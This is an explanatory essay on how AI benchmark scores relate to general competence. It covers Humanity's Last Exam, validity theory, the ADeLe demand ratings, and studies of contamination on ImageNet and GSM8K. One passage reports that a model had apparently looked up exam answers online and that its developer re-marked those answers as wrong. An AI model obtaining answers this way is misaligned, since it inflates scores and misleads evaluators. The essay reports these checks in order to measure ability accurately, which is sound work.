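# How benchmark performance relates to general competence in AI systems

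## What does a benchmark score claim, and what is general competence?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks look like exams, with hundreds or thousands of questions in mathematics, biology, law or programming, an answer key, and a percentage score. Companies publish these percentages when they release a new model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine benchmarks into a single number it calls an Intelligence Index. Journalists, investors and governments tend to read such numbers as signs of how capable AI systems have become in general.

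General competence is the ability to do well across many kinds of tasks, including unfamiliar ones and ones that need several skills at once. No set of questions covers all such tasks, so any claim about general competence based on a score is an inference. Its quality depends on how the test works and what "general" means.

### The parts of a benchmark

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example, since its makers intended it as the last broad academic exam of its kind. It contains 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm.

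The scoring rule turns answers into a number. On this exam, 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with five or more options, and the rest require a short exact answer. A second AI model compares each answer with the key, accepting equivalent forms such as a fraction in place of a decimal, and the score is the share it marks correct. The team published these 2,500 questions and kept others private as a held-out test set. If a system does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, a likely reason is contamination, which means that its training data included test questions or answers.

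A percentage means little without reference points such as the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing. On a test with four options per question, that is 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a guesser can expect to answer at most a fifth of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which comes to a little under 5% of the whole test, and almost none of the rest. Four of the eight models that Phan and colleagues tested scored below that level, including OpenAI's GPT-4o at 2.7%. The team had first tried each question on several leading models, and kept a multiple-choice question only if those models did worse on it than random guessing. This filter partly explains the low initial scores, and the team warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

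The human baseline is the score people get on the same questions, and it depends heavily on who answers them. For MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measured 34.5% for online crowd workers and estimated about 90% for specialists. A model that scores 60% could therefore be described as far above or far below human level, depending on which baseline is used.

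A benchmark's ceiling is the best score a perfect system could get. It is usually below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes and some questions have more than one defensible answer. In October 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous and erroneous questions in one of its tests. If 5% of a key is wrong, a system that answers everything correctly scores about 95%. A score of 99% on the same test is somewhat suspicious, because the system must have reproduced most of the key's errors.

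Then there is the margin of error. The best model on the full set in January 2025, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0%, or 200 questions out of 2,500. If one thinks of the questions as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{2500}} \approx 0.0054.$$

Twice that is about 1.1 percentage points, so a different draw of 2,500 questions could easily have put o1 between 6.9% and 9.1%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was second on the full set, with 6.6%. The 1.4-point gap is about as large as the margin of error on the difference between two such scores, so the order of the two models is not quite certain, although comparing them question by question would probably narrow the margin.

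The margin of error is much larger on small tests. Artificial Analysis gives a tenth of the weight in its index to a set of 40 hard questions from CritPt, a physics benchmark. A model that gets half of them right has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Running each question several times reduces the noise from variation in the model's answers, but not the error from having so few questions. The formula also accounts only for chance in which questions were selected. A leaked answer key can bias a score by 20 points even when the margin of error is small.

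### The common task method

Researchers settled technical disputes with shared tests before today's AI systems existed. In what they call the common task method, an organiser gives every team the same data, scores all entries on one metric fixed in advance, and publishes the ranking. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) begins its history of benchmarking in 1987, when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran its first benchmark for turning speech into text. The most sophisticated AI programs of the day could not beat statistical methods that rivals called "dumb". In 2012 an eight-layer neural network won the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. Its five best guesses missed the correct label on about 15% of the test pictures, against about 26% for the next team. That margin persuaded much of the field to switch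 to neural networks.

In both contests, the method let a group with an unfashionable approach win an argument with measured results, and it made results from different laboratories comparable. The drawback is that a whole field may end up optimizing for the metric. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, tells Quanta Magazine that they are "the mistake that made machine learning". The conclusions from 1987 and 2012 were also narrow. ImageNet results showed that one program labelled photographs better than another, and nobody needed a theory of general ability to use that finding. Language models make interpretation harder because a single model can take every exam, and people are tempted to treat the results as a measure of the model's mind.

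### From a score to results in the world

Suppose a company announces that its model scored 90% on a test of mathematical reasoning. A reader who concludes that the model will be useful at work is making three assumptions. The first is that the score reflects mathematical reasoning, an ability nobody can observe directly (psychologists call such an ability a construct). The second is that this ability is part of a wider competence that extends to other kinds of task. The third is that the wider competence produces results outside the test, in an office or a laboratory. Any one of these assumptions can be false even if the other two are true.

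A correct answer isn't good evidence of the ability being tested if the system reached it through faulty reasoning or looked it up. While collecting questions, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam found that models sometimes chose the correct option through faulty reasoning, so they encouraged contributors to change such questions, for instance by adding more answer choices. Anthropic took precautions against looked-up answers when it let its model Claude Mythos Preview search the internet during the exam, according to the page *Humanity's Last Exam* in a web version of its report on the model. It blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had another model read all the transcripts, and re-marked as wrong any answer that the model had evidently looked up. Without such checks, a high score might have measured skill at finding answer keys. Whether a test measures what its name suggests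 is the problem of construct validity, which has its own methods.

A test can also measure its named ability well but give little evidence about other abilities. Phan and colleagues think a high score on their benchmark would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not alone suggest that a system could do research by itself. More surprisingly, systems fail at some tasks that look far easier than the ones they have mastered. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Models from several companies get that question wrong, although the best models perform at gold-medal level in programming contests. In a person, the harder skill would be good evidence of the easier one, but readers usually carry this inference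 over to AI systems without noticing that it is based on people.

Broad competence need not turn into useful work. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index that Epoch computes from many benchmarks. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and a model can fall short of an employee and still be well worth its price. But the result shows that a model can lead on benchmarks without doing a job to a professional standard. Software can also be useful without general competence, as route-planning software is every day.

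Evidence for one step therefore does not support the next. For example, proof that no questions leaked before a mathematics test supports the claim that the score reflects mathematical ability, but it is not evidence about whether the same system can plan a clinical trial.

### Three senses of general competence

People who argue about whether AI systems are "general" often mean different things by the word, and a score may be good evidence of generality in one sense but poor evidence of it in another.

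Breadth is the simplest, and a system has it if it performs well on many tasks. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011) discusses the two standard examples of systems that lack it, IBM's Deep Blue and Watson. Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It was superb by the agreed measure, but it could do nothing else unless programmers substantially rewrote it. Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. This looked much more like breadth, since the quiz covers history, science, films and wordplay. Yet Watson failed on a question about a city's two airports that is easy for anyone who flies often through Chicago. Moving it into health care or a call centre would have required heavy reprogramming and people to score new data by hand, which Adams and colleagues compare to performing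 brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. Both were narrow systems, built for one task or a few and of little use outside them. Watson is the more instructive example because the variety of the questions concealed that the task was always to give a short answer to a short clue.

Generality can also mean how quickly a system learns a task that neither it nor its designers prepared for. Adams and colleagues take their goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who in 2005 called for "educable" systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. They also require that the system take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, later made efficient learning the core of a formal definition of intelligence. Breadth and the ability to learn don't always occur together. A company could achieve impressive breadth by combining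 a thousand narrow programs in one product that never learns anything. A five-year-old can learn a new game in minutes but would fail almost every exam in this section.

The remaining sense is skill combination, the use of several separately learned skills together in one task. A system might score well on separate tests of reading German, doing arithmetic and writing polite letters. If a user then gives it a German invoice with an error in the total and asks for a letter to the supplier, it has to read the invoice, notice the error, and keep track of the correct total while it works on the letter's tone. The three good scores perhaps make success likely, but none of the tests measured whether the system can use the skills together.

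A single language model today can answer questions in all the subjects of Humanity's Last Exam without anyone rewriting it between chemistry and Hebrew, so the complaint against Deep Blue no longer applies to such models in its original form. It is harder to say how much of this breadth comes from efficient learning, because developers train the models on an enormous amount of text, and a task that would be new to a person may be very familiar to the model. A fixed exam is poorly suited to settling this, because its questions stop being unfamiliar soon after publication.

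### How quickly fixed tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. MMLU became saturated when leading models passed 90%. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors built a harder benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, for this reason, as they explain in the journal version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

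Nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries contributed questions to the benchmark, with a prize pool of $500,000 to attract them. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that would defeat the leading models, and about 13,000 succeeded. Human reviewers then reduced these to the final set. In January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini got 13.4%, but only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools in November 2026.

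"With tools" means that the model could search the web and run code during the exam, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The *Humanity's Last Exam* page for Claude Mythos Preview lists scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. If tools also add about eight points to Fable 5.2's score, the comparable rise is from 8% to the mid-60s in 22 months. The starting score was also a little artificially low, because the organisers had picked questions that the models of 2024 failed. Even so, the rise covers most of the scale on a test that was designed to last.

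At 74% the exam can still distinguish a strong model from a weaker one, but testers have begun to replace it. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis swapped it in its index for HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% that month. The firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original under "Legacy Evaluations", together with MMLU-Pro, the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond and a 2025 mathematics competition. Private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index, which should at least make the questions less likely to end up in training data.

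Scores may have climbed this fast because models became more able in general, because developers prepared them for this style of question, or because the answers leaked, and the curve would look much the same in each case. Saturated questions can still be used to distinguish between models. On the simple prompts of Kelly and colleagues, the top five models score between 96% and 98% on single attempts, so they are almost indistinguishable. The team also groups its prompts into families of four close variants and counts a family as passed only if the model succeeds consistently across it. By that rule, the same five models average 85.8% and range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Part of this drop is expected, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent attempts would succeed on all four only about 89% of the time. But someone who uses a system every day also faces a growing chance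 of failure with repeated use, which the single-attempt score doesn't show.

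## How is it tested whether a benchmark measures the ability it names?

Psychologists faced this problem before AI researchers did, because they have no true value of intelligence or anxiety to check a test against. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a solution in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct, the trait or ability a test is meant to measure, comes with a theory of how it relates to other things. For example, people who have more of it should do better at some tasks and no better at others. If test scores follow the predicted pattern, that is evidence that the test measures the construct, and if they don't, either the test or the theory is wrong. On this view, researchers validate a particular interpretation of the scores, so the same set of arithmetic problems can be a valid test of arithmetic and a poor test of reasoning.

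### Five kinds of evidence about one maths test

GSM8K, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021, is a set of grade-school math word problems. Solving a typical problem means working out someone's total purchases or earnings in several steps. The system's short answer must match the key exactly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as its worked example of a benchmark meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning.

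Face validity is the degree to which a test appears, on inspection, to measure the ability it names. GSM8K has it because its problems are about quantities and take several steps. Face validity is the easiest kind of evidence to get, but also the weakest, because a model could reach the same answers by recalling similar problems.

Content validity is the degree to which a benchmark's questions cover all the important parts of the ability it names. GSM8K covers grade-school arithmetic well, but it is a poor test of mathematical reasoning as a whole because it leaves out geometry and proof. Bean and colleagues give an example of a less obvious gap in AIME, an American school competition that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from AIME problems would not predict how well models handle larger numbers, which they struggle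 with.

A benchmark has convergent validity to the degree that its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity to the degree that they differ from scores on tests of other abilities. Suppose that, across thirty models, GSM8K scores correlate at 0.9 with scores on a second maths test. This supports convergent validity, but if the GSM8K scores also correlate at 0.9 with scores on a history quiz, both maths tests may be measuring something broader, such as the size of the model or how well it follows instructions. Language models' scores tend to rise together across very different tests, so discriminant evidence is scarce even though convergent evidence is easy to get. GSM8K scores may also partly reflect reading comprehension, which its makers acknowledged is part of the difficulty. To test this, one could reword the problems in plainer English and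 leave the sums unchanged. If a weak model's score then rose sharply, the original score had partly measured reading.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance on tasks outside the test. For GSM8K, one could test whether models with higher scores make fewer mistakes when they check expense claims. Buyers care most about this kind of evidence, but it takes a lot of work to collect, because someone has to measure performance on the job. It also doesn't establish the other kinds of validity. A history quiz might forecast accuracy on expense claims quite well because larger models are better at both.

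Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions. They are more doubtful about the inference from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", which most readers of a headline score make.

### Can any dataset stand for a general ability?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that this step can never succeed for truly general abilities. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. The rooms hold arbitrary groups of objects, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

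Raji and colleagues mainly criticized the use of ImageNet and GLUE, a 2018 collection of nine language tasks. Researchers had come to treat results on these as progress in vision and in language understanding generally. But every dataset is a finite collection that particular people assembled from particular sources for their own purposes. More than a hundred of the thousand categories in the ImageNet contest, for instance, are dog breeds. A general ability has no agreed boundary, so there is no complete list of tasks from which to draw a fair sample. A score therefore measures performance on one collection and does not support a claim about "visual understanding". A larger dataset would still be an arbitrary collection. Raji and colleagues wanted benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks, along with other ways of studying systems, such as audits and error analysis.

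A defender of benchmarks can reply that all measurement relies on finite samples, and that a poll of a thousand voters is informative about millions. No single test has to be adequate if different tests have different flaws. Bean and colleagues accept a modest version of this when they write that combining several measures of a concept can help where no single measure is good enough. The statistics behind the reply are simple. Suppose each test score equals the true ability plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two tests have correlation $\rho$. The average of $k$ tests then has an error of

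$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}.$$

If each test has an error of 10 points and the errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), averaging 16 tests cuts the error to 2.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, averaging the same 16 tests leaves an error of 5.4 points, and adding more tests cannot bring it below 5.

The reply depends on how many flaws the tests share, and AI benchmarks share quite a few. Most pose questions in text and require short answers that a computer can mark, and many have leaked into training data. An average also can't reveal anything about abilities that every test omits. The comparison with a poll fails here too, because pollsters know who the voters are, but nobody has a list of the tasks that make up "general intelligence". Where someone can specify the range of tasks, as with grade-school arithmetic, a good sample can represent the whole. Raji and colleagues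 seem right that a score shouldn't be equated with a general ability, but their argument doesn't show that a varied set of tests provides no information about one. How much it provides depends on what the tests actually require and how carefully their makers chose the questions.

### How benchmark makers choose and defend their questions

Bean and colleagues examined this choice in a systematic review. They started with 46,114 articles published at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened the articles for relevance, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445. To be included, an article had to introduce a new benchmark, or substantially change an old one, and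 report how language models performed on it.

The reviewers answered 21 questions about each article, covering how it defined the ability, where the benchmark's questions came from, how the scoring worked and what the makers claimed. For 46 articles, two people answered the 21 questions separately, and their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, so the percentages are approximate.

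Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the ability they meant to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness", so only about four in ten benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5%.

The sampling of questions was weaker. About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever questions are easy to get, and 12.3% relied on it entirely. Random sampling from a defined range of tasks appeared in 17.1%, and 55.2% used some targeted sampling, in which the makers map out the range of tasks and pick questions to cover it. Makers reused material from earlier benchmarks in 42.6% of cases, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

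Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so most rankings had no margin of error. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others of similar abilities, which is the minimum needed to claim convergent validity.

The review covers conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review, a gap that matters for headline scores. A paper may also describe a good benchmark without justifying it. Still, a reader who knows only a benchmark's name has little reason to assume that anyone checked whether it measures what the name suggests.

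Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and they apply each of them to GSM8K:

| Recommendation | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear about its scope, but does not separate reading from reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Slips in arithmetic can lower the score; a calculator should be built into the benchmark |
| Build a representative set of questions | Writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results, but there are no reworded versions |
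| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Needs held-out questions; models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Large sample, repeated runs, standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | Missing from the original paper; later researchers did it and used it to improve models |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Compares itself with older maths sets, but does not explain how maths problems relate to logical reasoning |

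### ADeLe: rating what each question demands

Bean and colleagues suggest separating reading from reasoning in GSM8K by rating how much of each skill every problem requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues do this on a large scale in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026), using a method called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. They had described the method in a 2025 preprint with the same title.

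The team wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand at levels from 0 to 5+, with three sample questions per level. Eleven cover cognitive skills, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover features that make a question harder whatever its subject. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that a similar question has appeared in books, tests or online. Volume is based on how long a competent person would need to answer the question. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong.

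Level 0 means the question makes no such demand. Above that, the team aimed to make each level about ten times as selective as the one below, so that roughly one person in ten could meet level 2 and one in 10,000 could meet level 5. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 run roughly from elementary school to graduate study.

The team then collected questions from 20 benchmarks that had appeared in good venues and on which models of GPT-4's level scored under 75%. It took at most 500 questions from each of 63 tasks and discarded those that seemed faulty or hard to mark, which left 16,108. GPT-4o then reasoned step by step to give each question a level on each rubric, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

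One of the examples in the *Nature* supplement is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. Its ratings were as follows:

| Level | Demands rated at this level |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences (which include medicine) |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, volume |
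| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one does and doesn't know |
| 0 | Abstraction, understanding other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |

Classifying this question as "reasoning" would be inaccurate, because a model that fails it most likely lacks the necessary medical knowledge. The team combines such ratings for all the questions in a benchmark into a demand profile, which shows how many questions fall at each level of each demand.

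The same ratings allow the team to measure models. For each ability, it plots a model's success rate against the level of demand, using only questions in which no other demand is higher. The medical question therefore counts towards the curve for applied sciences at level 5. It does not count towards the curve for identifying relevant information at level 2, because failures there would mostly reflect the medicine. An easy question about population does count there, since it needs level 2 on that ability and at most level 1 on everything else. The team then fits a curve of the form

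$$P(\text{success at level } d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(d-a)}},$$

where $k$ sets the steepness and $a$ is the ability, the level at which the model succeeds half the time. The 18 values of $a$ make up the model's ability profile, a set of separate scores in place of one total.

An ability defined this way should depend less on the mix of questions than a percentage does. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the questions on its natural-science curve correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower the percentage to below 40% but would not change the success rate at each level or the ability.

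Combining the two profiles gives a prediction of whether the model will succeed on a question it hasn't seen. For example, a hypothetical model might have an ability of 4 on every scale. The simplest rule in the supplement applies the curve above, with $k = 1$, to each demand. On the medical question this gives 0.27 for applied sciences, 0.50 for natural sciences and 0.98 for each demand at level 0. Leaving aside a term for lucky guesses, the predicted chance of success is the geometric mean of the 18 values, which is about 0.81 for the medical question and 0.96 for the population question.

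The order is right, but 0.81 looks too high for a question that needs more medical knowledge than the model has. The model can meet the other seventeen demands at least half the time, and these dilute the effect of the one it usually can't meet. In tests on 15 models, the success rates predicted by this rule differed from the observed rates by about 20 percentage points on average. The team's main predictor is a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, which they train separately for each model on the 19 numbers. Its predictions were off by an average of about one point on familiar tasks and four on unseen benchmarks.

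### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

A good test of an ability should have questions at many levels of that ability and make few demands on other abilities. Many of the 20 benchmarks fail to meet one of these requirements. The Civil Service Examination set, whose makers present it as a test of logical reasoning, also makes considerable demands on knowledge and several other abilities. The "Reasoning" part of the LiveBench benchmark has the same problem. The questions in TimeQA and TempReason, two tests of reasoning about time, cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can hardly distinguish between reasoners of slightly different ability.

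In an essay urging others to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team gives validity percentages for 14 benchmarks. SciBench, a set of college science problems, has the highest at 40%, followed by the olympiad problems of Omni-Math at 33%. Nine of the 14 get 0%, including sets drawn from the SAT and from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The percentage appears to be the overlap between the abilities a benchmark is said to measure and those it does measure, as a share of all the abilities in either group. This standard is harsh, because a test on which every question needed level 3 logic would be insensitive by the team's criteria, although nobody could pass it without logic. A benchmark that gets 0% may still require the ability it names, but its scores are poor evidence of how much of that ability a model has.

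These differences help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's plain-language summary of the work, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another that makes different demands.

### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues judge predictions by AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

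| Information used to predict success | New questions from familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Six of the 19 numbers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

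The full set of ratings predicts at least as well as every alternative in every column. Its lead over the language model that reads the text grows as the questions become less familiar, which is what one would hope to see if the scales capture something general. Predicting from a benchmark's average score would get 0.5 in every column, because it assigns the same chance to every question. Microsoft's summary reports that the method's predictions are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the share of correct predictions. On unseen benchmarks, the AUROC is 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, a stronger model.

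The bottom row counts against the benchmarks. A question's unusualness, length and guessability have nothing to do with the ability a benchmark names, yet they alone predict a good deal of a model's success. Zhou and colleagues connect unusualness with contamination, length with bundling many easy steps into one question, and guessability with the choice of answer format.

### Chosen abilities and machine ratings

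The ADeLe Team chose its 18 scales in advance, drawing on research in psychology, animal cognition and AI. The usual alternative is factor analysis, which infers abilities from how scores vary together across many models. The team objects that the results of factor analysis depend on which models are studied. For example, one analysis in 2023 found three underlying abilities, and another found one. An ADeLe profile uses only one model's answers, so it doesn't depend on which other models are studied.

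But good predictions do not show that the list of abilities is the right one. Six numbers predict results on unseen benchmarks almost as well as 19, and a single difficulty rating scores only 0.05 lower. Some scales also overlap heavily in the questions collected, with abstraction correlating above 0.8 with two others. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as someone then builds and tests predictive models. That is fine for forecasting, but it weakens the claim that a profile describes a model's actual abilities.

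GPT-4o's ratings are another possible weak point, especially as GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested. Five members of the team rated 900 examples by hand and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 0.83 and gave similar predictions. GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters were, on average, almost unrelated to its own failures on the questions. These results support the choice of rater, but they give less support to the rubrics, because the human raters belonged to the team that developed them.

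The questions cover some abilities thinly. According to counts on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's project page, *ADeLe v1.0*, about a third of the questions come from a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, while the task devoted to spatial reasoning supplies 34. All the questions are text. Few reach level 5, and the best of the 15 models, which date from 2024 or early 2025, still answered many of those correctly. Some of their abilities were therefore estimated at above 5, the top of the rubrics. Those estimates depend on the fitted curve and on an assumption that success falls to zero by level 20, and estimates for stronger models would depend on that assumption even more. The team proposes a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

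In these tests, ADeLe predicted only whether models would correctly answer benchmark questions with known answers. An AUROC of 0.75 on an unseen benchmark is evidence that it can predict performance from one benchmark to another. Only studies of real work can show whether it also predicts performance in a job.

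## Do scores hold up when the questions are new, altered or kept secret?

A model trained on an exam's questions and answers may score well without having much of the ability the exam is meant to measure. Researchers can test for this by giving the model questions it cannot have seen. If its score falls, familiarity with the original questions may explain the drop, but the new questions may also be harder. Most of the effort in these experiments goes into distinguishing between these two explanations.

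### Tests rebuilt from scratch

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image-recognition programs against the same ImageNet photographs, and many suspected that this had inflated the scores. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test, described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, hired workers on the same crowdsourcing platform to check the labels under the original instructions, and sampled 10,000 images. They then ran dozens of programs on these images, including some older than the 2012 winner and some of the best from 2018.

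Every program scored roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower. The best one fell from 83% to 72%. With five guesses per picture, it fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. Chance can't explain drops of this size, since a test with 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point.

If tuning was to blame, the newest programs should have suffered most, because researchers had arrived at them after the most trials on the old images. In fact they tended to suffer slightly less. Across all the programs, the two scores followed a straight line:

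$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2.$$

A program that was 10 points better than another on the old test was therefore about 11 points better on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues also recovered the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images in their pool. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the programs performed poorly with even this small difference.

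ImageNet was thus a good guide to which programs were better, but not to how good any of them was. People who said that programs had overtaken humans at recognising photographs were relying on percentage scores, which changed by more than ten points with small differences in how workers vetted the pictures.

Language models may have seen a benchmark's questions in training, a risk the ImageNet programs didn't face, because their training data includes a large part of the public internet. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made a new version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Human writers produced 2,108 problems without help from any language model. The team at Scale AI removed those with errors and those on which a second solver got a different answer, then cut more so that the answers were about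 as large as in GSM8K. The remaining 1,205 problems make up GSM1k.

Three checks indicated that the new problems were no harder than those in GSM8K. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

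The team tested the other models between April and July 2024. The largest drop on the new problems was about 8 points, and nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and Mistral's family scored lower. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models scored almost as well as they had on the old problems. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had real ability, though less than its old score suggested.

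The leading models may have avoided a drop in scores because their developers filtered test questions out of the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic that having seen the questions made little difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for its largest model only. The reasoning seems sound, though it rests on one case.

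### Altered questions

An easier approach is to change old questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same steps to the answer. A further test, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

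These are the scores, in percent, for four of the 25 models:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple suggested that language models match questions to patterns in their training data rather than reasoning. The paper became a standard reference for people who doubt that these models can think, but both parts of its evidence have since weakened.

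The drop from new names and numbers was small for most models, and 100 questions is a small sample. A score of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which is larger than most of the drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact in their main significance test, and they acknowledge that the result is not significant under a test that allows for error in both scores. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the same models with a method that links each altered question to its original. Only eight showed a significant change. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for that removed the effect in half of the eight. One of the eight, Phi-2, no longer did significantly worse on the altered questions when it could write a program to do the sums,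 so it probably struggled with the arithmetic.

The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops, which sampling error cannot explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, and the models' scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the new clauses and judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant. On the questions with those 117 clauses, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

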